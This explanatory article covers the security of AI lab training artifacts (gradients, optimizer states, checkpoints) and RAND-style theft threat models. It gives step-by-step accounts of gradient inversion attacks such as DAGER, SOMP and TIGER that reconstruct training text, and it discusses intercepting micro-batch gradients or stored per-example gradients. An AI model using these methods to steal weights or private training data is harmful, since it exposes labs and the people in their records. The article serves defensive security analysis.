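# Security of gradients, optimizer states and checkpoints at AI labs

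## What a training run produces and who might want it

A large language model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which together hold the model's abilities. A training run is the computation that finds those numbers. It ends with the final weights, which the lab deploys or intends to deploy, and produces gradients, optimizer states, checkpoints, settings and logs along the way. All of these are training artifacts. Some last for seconds, others stay in storage until the lab deletes them, and several are larger than the finished model.

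RAND (2024), a US nonprofit research organisation, studied how labs can protect weights from theft and described them as the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work. The study excluded training data, source code and architecture (the model's structure before training begins). A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model at some point in training, falls within the study's scope because it contains weights. A gradient does not contain weights, and a training log may hold much of the information RAND excluded.

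### One training step

Training repeats a short loop. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds in a batch of them. In the forward pass the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares these predictions with the token that really follows. The comparison yields one number, the loss, which measures the model's error on the batch. The backward pass then computes, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of results is the gradient, and it has one entry per weight:

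$$g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $w_i$ is one of the weights. The optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to change each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of $g_i$ from $w_i$. Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, also keeps two running averages per weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale each change. The optimizer state is the set of numbers that an optimizer carries over from one step to the next. The program normally discards the gradient once the optimizer has used it, then starts the next batch.

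*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1.04 trillion weights. Pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million, which works out at about 230,000 steps.

No single chip can hold such a model, so labs spread the work over hundreds or thousands of accelerators (specialised processors, mostly GPUs). *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, data parallelism, in which several copies of the model each process part of the batch, compute different gradients, and average them before updating. The gradient therefore crosses the network at every step. In the ring scheme that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) describes, each of $N$ copies sends and receives $2(N-1)/N$ times the gradient's size, which is nearly double when $N$ is large. To reduce this traffic when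 training a model of 1.6 trillion weights, the Chinese lab DeepSeek rounded most of the gradient to 16 bits before sending it, then summed it in 32 bits at the receiving end, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent by running much the same training loop on different material. Kimi K2's post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts.

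DeepSeek's version stores more data. Its engineers trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single final model, keeping every teacher's weights in central storage. Their system also keeps logs that, unlike gradients, anyone can read. It records each token that a model generates in this stage as soon as it appears. For every sandbox (an isolated computer in which an agent practises), it records each command and its result, so engineers can replay any past session.

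### How large the artifacts are

In mixed-precision training, accelerators do most of the arithmetic on 16-bit (two-byte) numbers because that is fast. Many of the changes at each step are too small to register in a 16-bit number, so the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights and applies the changes there. Rajbhandari and colleagues count 16 bytes per weight for Adam: 2 for the working weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master copy and 4 for each of the two running averages. For a model of a trillion weights, that is about 16 terabytes (TB). Software may gather the gradient into a 32-bit buffer, where it takes up 4 TB instead of 2.

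| Artifact | Bytes per weight | Size at one trillion weights | Where it lives | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 2 TB | Accelerator memory | Until the next update |
| Gradient | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 TB | Accelerator memory, network links, sometimes host memory | Normally one step |
| Master weights (32-bit) | 4 | 4 TB | Accelerator or host memory | Until the next update |
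| Adam's running averages | 8 | 8 TB | Accelerator or host memory | Until the next update |
| Resumable checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB | Host memory, then remote storage | From minutes to as long as the lab keeps it |
| Settings and logs | – | Settings tiny, logs growing with the run | Storage | As long as the lab keeps them |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* still uses this accounting, and a partial check against a real run supports it. Kimi K2's 16-bit weights and 32-bit gradient buffer should take 6 bytes for each of its 1.04 trillion weights, or 6.2 TB, and *Kimi K2* gives approximately 6 TB, spread over 256 GPUs. Moonshot's engineers distributed the optimizer state across machines when they had many, and could move part of it to the host computers' ordinary memory when they had few.

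The optimizer's share varies more from lab to lab. Moonshot and DeepSeek both used a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of their weights. It keeps one running average per weight, while Adam keeps two. Other teams still use Adam but store its averages in fewer bits. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, fine-tunes a model of just under three trillion weights with both averages in 16 bits. The master copy and the averages then take 8 bytes per weight, or 10 with the working weights. At three trillion weights, that would take 24 to 30 TB, and their full checkpoint is around 28 TB.

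A resumable checkpoint holds everything needed to continue the run. It leaves out the gradient, so *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per weight instead of 16. *Benchmark Suite Results*, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that tests storage systems, lists checkpoints from 105 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion weights, or about 13 bytes per weight, up to 18 terabytes at the trillion-weight scale. The remaining contents are small and include files describing the architecture, the training settings and the state of the random number generator (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *LayerCheck*).

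Someone who only wants to run the trillion-weight model needs 2 TB of the 14 TB checkpoint. The other 12 TB are for continuing the training, so a thief who is after the model's abilities can leave them behind.

### Why runs save so many checkpoints

Hardware failures often interrupt large training runs. Han and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on a cluster of 16,000 accelerators, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected failures, about one every three hours, and faulty GPUs accounted for 58.7% of those failures. MLCommons points out that most such failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Sun and colleagues cite a report of failures as often as every 45 minutes.

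After each failure, the run restarts from its last checkpoint. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates the average loss for the largest Llama 3 model at 4,096 GPU-hours per failure if the lab saves every 30 minutes, and the total waste over the run at up to $15 million. A 54-day run that saved every 30 minutes would write about 2,600 checkpoints of several terabytes each, far more than anyone would want to keep.

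Saving checkpoints also takes time. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which checkpointing took up to 12% of total training time, and 43% in extreme cases. Feng and Bertoncini expected to need 75 to 90 minutes to write their 28 TB to a shared filesystem, but then rewrote the software and made the writes two to four times faster. Specialised storage can be much faster. StorageReview reports a benchmark in which one system wrote a simulated checkpoint of a 1.25-trillion-weight model in under 18 seconds and read it back in 29 seconds. An intruder with full access to such a system could copy an entire training state in well under a minute, though moving it out of the data centre would take much longer.

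Engineers return to earlier checkpoints after crashes, and sometimes also after a loss spike, which is a sudden jump in the model's error. DeepSeek's engineers found that simple rollbacks did not stop the spikes from recurring, so they built a detector that automatically triggers a short rollback and temporarily switches the run into a more stable mode. Moonshot reports no loss spikes in Kimi K2's pretraining.

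Labs also use checkpoints for evaluation and research. Moonshot's team used an early checkpoint of K2 to test which of three ways of repeating or rewriting the same training text taught the model more facts. Labs have to keep a copy for this purpose after they no longer need it for crash recovery, and it may well end up with people who don't help run the cluster.

Checkpoints are stored in several places at once. TierCheck, a recent system by Han and colleagues, keeps small, compressed records of the latest updates in the memory of the local machine and another machine in the same rack. Less often, it writes complete checkpoints to remote storage in the background. It deletes the copies in memory only after the corresponding complete checkpoint is safely in remote storage. Han and colleagues tested this prototype on 16 GPUs, far fewer than a frontier cluster has, with models of up to 40 billion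 weights. LayerCheck divides checkpoints further by saving a layer of the model only when that layer has changed enough. After a failure, it assembles a working model from layers saved at different times.

Some of these designs also store or copy gradients, which are normally discarded after use. *Checkmate* replicates gradients over the network to save progress at every step, and Sun and colleagues describe an earlier system, LowDiff, that stores the gradient of each step. A lab that adopts such a method has to decide who may read the stored or copied gradients and when to delete them.

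### What a thief could gain

A lab stands to lose the model's capability, confidential training data, and knowledge of the training method. Gradients, optimizer states and checkpoints expose these to very different degrees.

RAND was concerned about the theft of a model's capability. Weights are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into a model, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024 it estimated that running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, but RAND thinks it might be possible to infer that from the structure of the weights. A thief who has both can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Any artifact that contains good weights carries this risk, including a late checkpoint or one of DeepSeek's specialist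 teacher models.

RAND worried less about training data because labs often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. That reasoning is fair for much pretraining text. It is less convincing for post-training, where Moonshot's material included prompts and scoring rubrics that its own staff wrote, and it does not hold when a hospital or a bank fine-tunes a model on its own records. A leak would then harm the people in the records as well as the lab. Gradients are the obvious artifact to worry about because each one is computed directly from the examples in its batch.

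The main settings of a training run fit on about a page. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs, which cover learning rates, batch sizes and the schedule by which both change. A lab that keeps its settings secret still has them in a configuration file. Logs can be more revealing than settings because they also record what went wrong. DeepSeek's engineers stopped their loss spikes with two techniques that they admit they do not fully understand. A rival could hardly have derived these techniques from theory, but could have found them in the records of the run.

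RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defence, because a lab is more likely to notice terabytes of data leaving. This helps protect checkpoints but not a settings file, which is small. RAND also acknowledges that an engineer can memorize an architecture and take it out that way.

### Who might try

RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords and unpatched software to wiretaps and armed break-ins. It matched these to five classes of attacker and set a security level for each. It also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time had already leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral. Neither leak involved gradients or optimizer states, so the case for guarding those rests on laboratory research and on reasoning about what they contain.

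RAND's list of ways outside attackers can get in includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, a route particularly relevant to training artifacts. A lab may carefully guard the servers that run its deployed model and still lose a nearly identical model from a storage folder that a research team set up for an experiment and forgot.

Insiders can take training artifacts without breaking in. RAND's experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that staff are a significant source of risk, whether an outsider bribes them, blackmails them or plants them through the hiring process. Training artifacts are harder to defend against insiders than the finished model is. Most people who use the final weights never need to read them, so a lab can put them behind an interface that returns answers and resists copying. But resuming a run requires reading the whole checkpoint, and an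 engineer investigating a loss spike may want to compare the logs, the settings and several checkpoints.

Many labs rent their machines from cloud companies, and all of them depend on other firms' chips, network equipment and software. RAND lists equipment, outside code and vendors with access to information as separate routes to the weights. Suppliers may have a more direct route to training artifacts. Gradients cross network links at every training step, and in Applied Compute's setup both the gradients and the optimizer state pass through the host computer's memory. Unless the hardware encrypts that memory, whoever controls the host can in principle read it without waiting for a checkpoint.

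## How training text is recovered from gradients

Gradient inversion means reconstructing the training examples in a batch from the gradient computed on them. Most research on it concerns federated learning, in which several organisations (the clients) train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client computes a gradient on its own records and sends only that to a central server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. The usual attacker in these studies is an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to work out the records from the gradients. Someone who copied gradients from a lab's network or memory could try the same methods, but the batches would be much larger.

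### One example and one layer

Linear layers hold most of a language model's weights. A linear layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, and adds a second list of weights, the bias $b$:

$$z = Wx + b$$

The backward pass computes an error signal $\delta$ for the layer. It has one entry per output, which measures how much the loss would change if that output changed slightly. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output $z_i$, in proportion to the input $x_j$, so its gradient is $\delta_i x_j$. The bias $b_i$ shifts $z_i$ directly, so its gradient is just $\delta_i$. For the whole layer:

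$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta$$

Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by one entry of the error signal, and the bias gradient lists those entries. Dividing a row by the matching bias gradient entry recovers the input.

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, an input of $(2, -1, 3)$ and an error signal of $(0.5, -0.2)$. The attacker sees

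$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.0 & -0.5 & 1.5 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 & -0.6 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Dividing the top row by 0.5 gives $(2, -1, 3)$, and so does dividing the bottom row by $-0.2$. This works for a layer of any size, as long as at least one entry of the error signal is nonzero. Many language models have no biases, but the attacker can still find the input up to a scale factor, because every row is a multiple of the input.

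Now add another example to the batch, with input $(0, 4, 1)$ and error signal $(0.1, 0.3)$. The program sums the two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \begin{bmatrix} 1.0 & -0.1 & 1.6 \\ -0.4 & 1.4 & -0.3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Dividing the top row by 0.6 gives about $(1.67, -0.17, 2.67)$, a blend of five parts of the original input to one part of the new one. Dividing the bottom row by 0.1 gives $(-4, 14, -3)$, which resembles neither input. A language model produces such mixtures even from a single sentence, because each layer receives a separate vector, or list of numbers, for every token.

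The embedding table, where the model looks up a starting vector for each token, leaks in a simpler way. If a token does not occur in the batch, its row has no effect on the loss and its gradient is zero. The attacker can therefore list the non-zero rows to learn which tokens the batch contained, though not their order. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, tried this on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and found 866 of the 921 distinct tokens with no false positives. The method works less well on models such as GPT-2, which use the same table for input and output, because every row receives some gradient. The team still found 875 of 906 tokens, but about four in five entries on its list were wrong.

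### Matching the gradient

In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han published an attack that does not depend on the form of any one layer. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, write it as a search for the input $x$ and label $y$ whose gradient comes closest to the observed one, $g^*$:

$$\min_{x,\,y} \; d\big(\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x, y),\; g^*\big)$$

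Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $d$ is a measure of distance. The attacker starts with a dummy input, often random noise, runs it through a copy of the model and computes its gradient. The attacker then adjusts the dummy input, rather than the weights as in ordinary training, to bring its gradient closer to the observed one, and repeats this many times. If the two gradients end up nearly equal, the dummy input may closely resemble the real one.

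Zhu, Liu and Han's public code attacked small image networks, and later work extended the method to larger ones. The method suits images because a pixel that is slightly off still looks nearly right. In text, a vector halfway between two tokens does not correspond to any token, so the attacker has to round each recovered vector to the nearest real token and may choose the wrong one. The method can also recover the right words in the wrong order. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the input vector, where the part that encodes a token's identity dominates the part that encodes its position.

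Their example shows both problems. One of the two sentences in the batch was "mary is shorter than five feet." The 2019 attack returned "broken.meries youth area finals", and TAG, a refinement from 2021, returned "feet than .eth mary is shorter". LAMP, from 2022, alternates between adjusting the vectors and shuffling the words, and uses a separate language model to score how well each version reads.

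Researchers mostly score such attacks with ROUGE, which measures how much the recovered text overlaps with the original, here on a scale from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that on GPT-2 with short sentences, the LAMP attack had a ROUGE-1 score of 73 for a single sentence but 9 for a batch of eight.

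### Testing every token

DAGER, an attack by Petrov and his colleagues, exploits the fact that text is made of discrete tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so an attacker who can check whether a given token was in the batch can check them all.

In the example with two inputs, the check uses the plane spanned by the inputs. Neither row of the gradient equals an input, but both rows lie in this plane, so the attacker can calculate from the gradient alone that every vector $(p, q, r)$ in the plane satisfies $13p + 2q = 8r$. Both true inputs pass this test, since $26 - 2 = 24$ and $0 + 8 = 8$. The vector $(1, 1, 1)$ fails, since 15 is not 8. The attacker cannot unmix the gradient, but can use this test to rule out almost every wrong candidate.

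*DAGER* applies the test to attention layers, the parts of a language model in which tokens exchange information. Each attention layer begins by multiplying the token vectors by three weight tables. For one of them, the query table $W_Q$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_Q} = Z^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

where $Q$ is the output of the multiplication and $Z$ contains one row for each token in the batch. Each row has $d$ numbers, and $d$ is the width of the layer. This is the sum from the worked example in matrix form, with the columns of the gradient in the role of the rows. If the batch holds $b$ tokens and $b$ is smaller than $d$, the columns can span at most $b$ of the $d$ available dimensions. In mathematical terms, the gradient has low rank. The vectors of all the tokens in the batch lie in the space that the columns span, provided that the error signals are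 not redundant, which Petrov and his colleagues say holds in practice. A random vector almost surely lies outside it.

The attack on a GPT-style model, which reads from left to right, then runs as follows:

1. The attacker takes the gradient of the first attention layer's query table and computes the space that its columns span.
2. For each token in the vocabulary and each position in a sentence, the attacker computes the vector that would enter this layer and measures its distance from the space. Rounding errors keep even true tokens from a distance of exactly zero, so the attacker keeps every token below a small threshold.
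3. The attacker uses the surviving tokens to build sentences. Each candidate beginning goes through the first block of the model, and the attacker tests the result against the space spanned by the second attention layer's gradient. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the attacker can reject a wrong continuation immediately.
4. When no sentence can grow any further, the attacker keeps the best ones, as many as the batch contained.

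In one experiment on GPT-2, whose layers were 768 wide, the batch contained 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total. The check at the first layer cut the candidates for the opening word from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the check at the second layer left only the 32 correct ones.

Scores stay close to perfect until the number of tokens in the batch approaches the width of the layer, then collapse. With film-review sentences of typically 14 to 27 words, the ROUGE-1 score on GPT-2 was 98 for 32 sentences, 3 for 64 and 0 for 128. On LLaMA-2 7B, whose layers are 4,096 wide, it was still 99.7 for 128 sentences, and on two sets of shorter sentences it was 98.2 and 99.5. A wider model therefore leaks more text per gradient, although an attack on 128 sentences took over two hours. The attack also recovered a single passage of 512 tokens perfectly from GPT-2, so length alone does not protect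 the text.

The attack is much weaker on models such as BERT, which process the whole sentence at once. Each vector depends on every word, so the attacker cannot build a sentence one token at a time and has to try up to ten million whole combinations of tokens. For batches of eight sentences, ROUGE-1 was between 37 and 74, depending on the dataset.

Fine-tuning often uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The gradient then covers far fewer numbers, but the text can still be recovered. *DAGER* scored 94 to 95 against a LoRA setup with fairly large added matrices. *MineGrad* (2026), an attack designed for LoRA, recovered text almost perfectly from BERT and RoBERTa and still worked when the added matrices had a rank of only 4, though its results got worse as the sequences got longer.

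### Newer attacks on harder cases

Feng and colleagues list two training conditions that older attacks on BERT relied on and that real projects often do not meet. The first is a trainable embedding table, which a client can freeze to stop the leak described above. The second is that dropout, a common technique that randomly disables part of the network at each step, is turned off. Dropout changes the gradient in a way the attacker cannot see directly. Their attack, GRAB, treats the pattern of disabled parts as another unknown and adjusts it together with the dummy text. It also searches systematically for the best word order. With the embedding table frozen and dropout on, GRAB scored a ROUGE-1 of 88 when recovering single short sentences from BERT's gradients, while LAMP scored 76.

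GRAB also needs less information about the batch. In earlier attacks, the attacker knew the correct label of each example and the exact length of each sentence. When Feng and colleagues withheld both and revealed only the length of the longest sentence, ROUGE-1 was 81 for 2 sentences, 66 for 16 and 54 for 32. With full information, the score for 32 sentences was 55, only one point higher.

SOMP is designed to recover several long texts when their gradients are mixed together. Li and Li (2026) tested it on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B. They found that DAGER often merges reviews that begin alike into one. SOMP first uses the structure of the attention layer to narrow the vocabulary to a pool of likely tokens, then assembles many candidate sentences from the pool. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced, picks the candidate that best explains the observed gradient, and subtracts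 that candidate's share. It then looks for the next sentence in the remainder, and continues until it has as many sentences as the batch contained.

On batches of eight film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, with GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 88 on ROUGE-1 and 74 on ROUGE-2, while DAGER scored 69 and 39. On batches of sixteen, SOMP scored 76 and DAGER 32. Li and Li label these two scores ROUGE-L, but they may be ROUGE-2, because the paper's appendix lists the matching numbers for smaller batches under that name. SOMP also worked in five languages on Qwen3-8B, with scores at batch size 16 ranging from 73 in French to 84 in Chinese. Li and Li plot results for batches of up to 128 reviews and report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches that large, though they do not claim exact recovery.

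A small error in the gradient can push true tokens over the threshold in DAGER's yes-or-no test, so that the test rejects them. To handle imprecise gradients, *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the test with a gradual search. The attacker starts from a random vector and adjusts it until the vectors it produces in the first fifteen layers lie as close as possible to the spaces that the gradients span, then picks the token nearest to the adjusted vector. Because the search can end in a wrong answer, the attacker runs it from 500 different starting points and keeps the best result.

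On Gemma 3 4B, with sequences of 16 tokens, TIGER's ROUGE-1 score was 99 for one sequence and 92 for eight, slightly above DAGER's 94 and 86. The gap widened greatly when the team stored the gradients in BF16, a common 16-bit format. On batches of four, TIGER's score fell from 99 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. This comparison matters more to a lab because training systems often handle gradients in 16 bits, as DeepSeek's does when it sends them across the network. TIGER also recovers more text from models that read the whole sentence at once. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, it scored 60 for sixteen sequences of 16 tokens, compared with 23 for LAMP.

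Shrikanth and colleagues tried to overcome the limit that layer width places on DAGER. Their attacker is one of the clients and never sees another client's gradient directly. All clients receive the updated weights after each round, so the attacker subtracts the new weights from the old ones and divides by the learning rate to get the average gradient of the whole group. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each change, so the difference between successive sets of weights would not give the gradient so directly.

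Like SOMP, their method subtracts each sentence it accepts from the total, which makes the remaining ones easier to find. But it accepts a sentence only if the sentence's own gradient appears in the total at the same strength for at least three of its tokens, including one near the end. In a test on Pythia-160M, the total covered 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens, with more than twice as many tokens as the layer's width of 768. The method recovered 100 of the sentences exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 in seven later passes that found any. On totals with up to four times as many tokens as the width, its best result was 80% of the sentences. The full attack works only on models whose blocks run attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J. It also recovers less from longer texts. Recovery was complete for emails cut at 48 tokens but dropped sharply at 96.

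| Attack | Model | Batch | Result | What the attacker needs besides the current weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | LLaMA-2 7B | 128 short sentences | ROUGE-1 of 98 to 99.7 | Fewer tokens than the layer's width, precise gradients |
| GRAB (Feng and colleagues) | BERT | 32 short sentences | ROUGE-1 of 54 | Length of the longest sentence, usually the dropout settings |
| SOMP (Li and Li) | GPT-J-6B | 8 reviews of up to 512 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 88 | Number of examples |
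| TIGER (Kalikman and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B | 8 sequences of 16 tokens | ROUGE-1 of 92 | Number and lengths of the sequences, fewer tokens than the layer's width |
| Repeated subtraction (Shrikanth and colleagues) | Pythia-160M | 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens | 78% of sentences exact | A suitable model design, gradients without added noise |

The rows are not a ranking, since the models, texts and measures differ.

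### Why the attacker needs the weights

All five attacks in the table require the model's current weights, meaning those used to compute the gradient. Researchers treat this as a standard condition. *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025), for instance, assumes that the attacker always knows the model's structure, its current weights and the gradient. This is reasonable in federated learning, because the server sends the weights to every client. It is a much stronger assumption about someone who taps a cable in a lab's data centre.

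All but one of these methods require the model's weights as well as the gradient. To match gradients, the attacker has to run dummy text through the model. DAGER needs a token's vector from the embedding table to test that token, and the weights of the first block to assemble sentences. A thief with only the gradient could still compute the space it spans but would have no candidates to test against it. The exact division for a single example returns a vector that the attacker has to look up in the embedding table to interpret. The exception is the list of non-zero embedding rows, which can be read with only the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into numbered tokens. That list shows which tokens were in the text but not their order.

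This limits the added danger for a frontier lab. A thief with the current weights already has what RAND regards as the most valuable asset, and the gradient adds some of the training text. The gradient alone is of little use. It is less clear what a thief could do with a gradient and slightly older weights, such as those in the last checkpoint. The weights change only a little at each step, so the older ones might be close enough for a tolerant method like TIGER but not for DAGER's threshold.

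A hospital or bank that fine-tunes a public model on its own records is more exposed, because anyone can download the weights it uses at the first step. With LoRA, most of the weights stay the same throughout training, so an eavesdropper lacks only the small added matrices.

### How well the results hold up

The most sceptical evaluation concerns images. Valadi and colleagues tested gradient matching on modern image classifiers and three object detectors, and gave the attacker the correct labels. They concluded that reconstruction is improbable in modern, performance-optimised setups, even for a single image. All three detectors resisted the attack under normal training. Only the smallest, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable, and only when clients ran the model in inference mode instead of training mode.

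A Swedish case gave Valadi and colleagues a practical reason to ask when gradient inversion works. Two healthcare providers had used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues argue that a regulator can be too strict or too lenient if nobody knows when the attacks work.

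Their conclusion does not apply to text, and they do not claim that it does. They studied gradient-matching attacks, which were always the weaker approach for language. DAGER and its successors rely on a finite list of tokens, which has no equivalent for pixels. Modern image networks make it harder to search for a matching picture, but modern language models are usually wider, which lets the rank test handle more tokens at once.

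Doubts about the text attacks come mainly from papers that propose a competing attack. Shrikanth and colleagues ran DAGER and SOMP on their own test cases and report that neither recovered a single sentence exactly, even when the batch had fewer tokens than the layer's width. This is hard to reconcile with DAGER's near-perfect scores on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. The models were different, and a sentence with one wrong token fails exact recovery but still gets a high ROUGE score, but neither difference fully explains why no sentences were recovered exactly.

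Poor tuning can also make an attack look harmless. When Feng and colleagues ran LAMP on the large version of BERT, it scored 17 with its default settings and 76 with the settings its developers had recommended for that model. Valadi and colleagues found a similar problem with YOLOv8-nano, where the attack fails in ordinary 32-bit precision and needs 64-bit precision to work. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has tried hard to make it succeed.

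The finding that 16-bit gradients defeat DAGER is more credible because three of DAGER's five authors also worked on TIGER and had no reason to make their earlier attack look bad. Even so, *DAGER* reports scores above 99 for two newer LLaMA models at 16-bit precision. These conflicting results come from different models and possibly different 16-bit formats, so relying on rounding as a defence would be rash. Deliberate noise has a clearer effect. Every amount that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced their recovery to zero, and the highest amount tested on TIGER cut its score for eight sequences from 92 to 19.

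Newer attacks have relaxed the assumption of small batches less than any other. TIGER's largest batch on Gemma contained 128 tokens. Shrikanth and colleagues tested batches of up to 65,536 tokens, but the share of sentences they recovered approached zero as the number of tokens grew far beyond the layer's width. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 with batches of 67 million tokens, about a thousand times larger than the largest in those tests.

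## Gradients at the scale of a frontier training run

The most accurate attacks for recovering text from gradients work only when the batch has fewer tokens than the width of the model's layers. Pretraining batches at a frontier lab are thousands of times larger than that limit, so the gradient the optimizer uses is a poor target. But training also produces gradients from fewer tokens before combining them, and some of these are saved to disk.

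### What summing does to the text

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with batches of 67 million tokens. In a model with layers 16,384 wide, a batch that size has about 4,000 tokens for every dimension, so the gradient's columns almost certainly span the whole space. Every token in the vocabulary then passes DAGER's test, and the attacker learns nothing from it.

Now suppose that one group of accelerators processes 8,192 of those tokens, and a thief copies its gradient before the software adds it to the others. This gradient spans at most half of the dimensions. A vector pointing in a random direction lies outside a space of $r$ dimensions by about

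$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{r}{d}}$$

of its own length, where $d$ is the layer's width. For 8,192 tokens that is 0.71, while a token from the batch is at a distance of zero, apart from rounding errors. For 16,000 tokens the figure drops to 0.15, and from 16,384 onwards it can be zero for every candidate.

The limit is not absolute, since SOMP still recovered meaningful text from 128 film reviews, which could contain up to 65,536 tokens, 16 times the width of the models that Li and Li attacked. But film reviews share many words, so some of the overlap between the recovered and original text at that size may come from good guessing.

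The gradient is large enough to hold the text of the whole batch. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so the batch would fit in about 140 MB, while the gradient of a trillion-weight model takes at least 2 TB. Recovering the text is hard because the gradient combines millions of overlapping contributions, and no published attack comes close to separating them.

### Gradients before they are summed

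Each group of accelerators splits its share of the batch into micro-batches and adds the gradient from each one to a running total. A batch of 67 million tokens makes 8,192 micro-batches of 8,192 tokens, or 32 for each of 256 groups. If Kimi K2's 230,000 steps had taken 60 days, each step would have lasted about 22 seconds and each micro-batch about 0.7 seconds. The running total would have held the first micro-batch's gradient alone for less than a second. But a thief who could read the total after every micro-batch could recover each later gradient by subtracting the previous reading.

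A thief using DAGER would need only the gradients of the query matrices in two layers. At a width of 16,384, each of these gradients takes up about half a gigabyte in 16-bit precision, so the size of frontier models, which RAND counts as an advantage for defence, offers little protection here. However, software usually splits such wide matrices across several accelerators, so the thief would have to collect every slice.

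TIGER copes best with 16-bit gradients, but Kalikman and colleagues tested it on at most 256 tokens at once. On GPT-style models it makes 3,000 adjustments from each of 500 starting points for every token, which would come to about 12 billion adjustments for 8,192 tokens. TIGER did better when the tokens formed one sequence. With 128 tokens and slightly noisy gradients, its ROUGE-1 score was 91 for one sequence and 40 for eight. This could help a thief, because a lab's micro-batch may well be a single long document. An attack on such a micro-batch looks possible in principle, but it would be expensive and nobody has demonstrated it at this scale.

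### Gradients kept on disk

Some research teams deliberately store gradients of single examples, which are the most revealing kind. They use them for training data attribution, which estimates how individual training examples affected a given output. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, list debugging, safety audits and the search for poisoned data among its uses. A common estimate of an example's influence is

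$$I = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

where $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient for the output under investigation, $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient for the training example, and $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current weights. Recomputing every training gradient for each query would take too long, so teams compute them once and keep them.

Gradients for individual examples are rarely stored whole. For a model of 32 billion weights, one example's gradient takes 62.4 GB in 16 bits. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes how to reduce it to 115.6 kilobytes by projecting it onto far fewer dimensions and storing little more than the signs. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes an index that covers an entire corpus, the 365 million examples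 used to pretrain a model of 8 billion weights. Li and colleagues went up to a model of 70 billion weights and 3.8 million examples. At 115.6 kilobytes each, 3.8 million compressed gradients would take about 440 GB, which a thief could copy far more easily than a frontier model.

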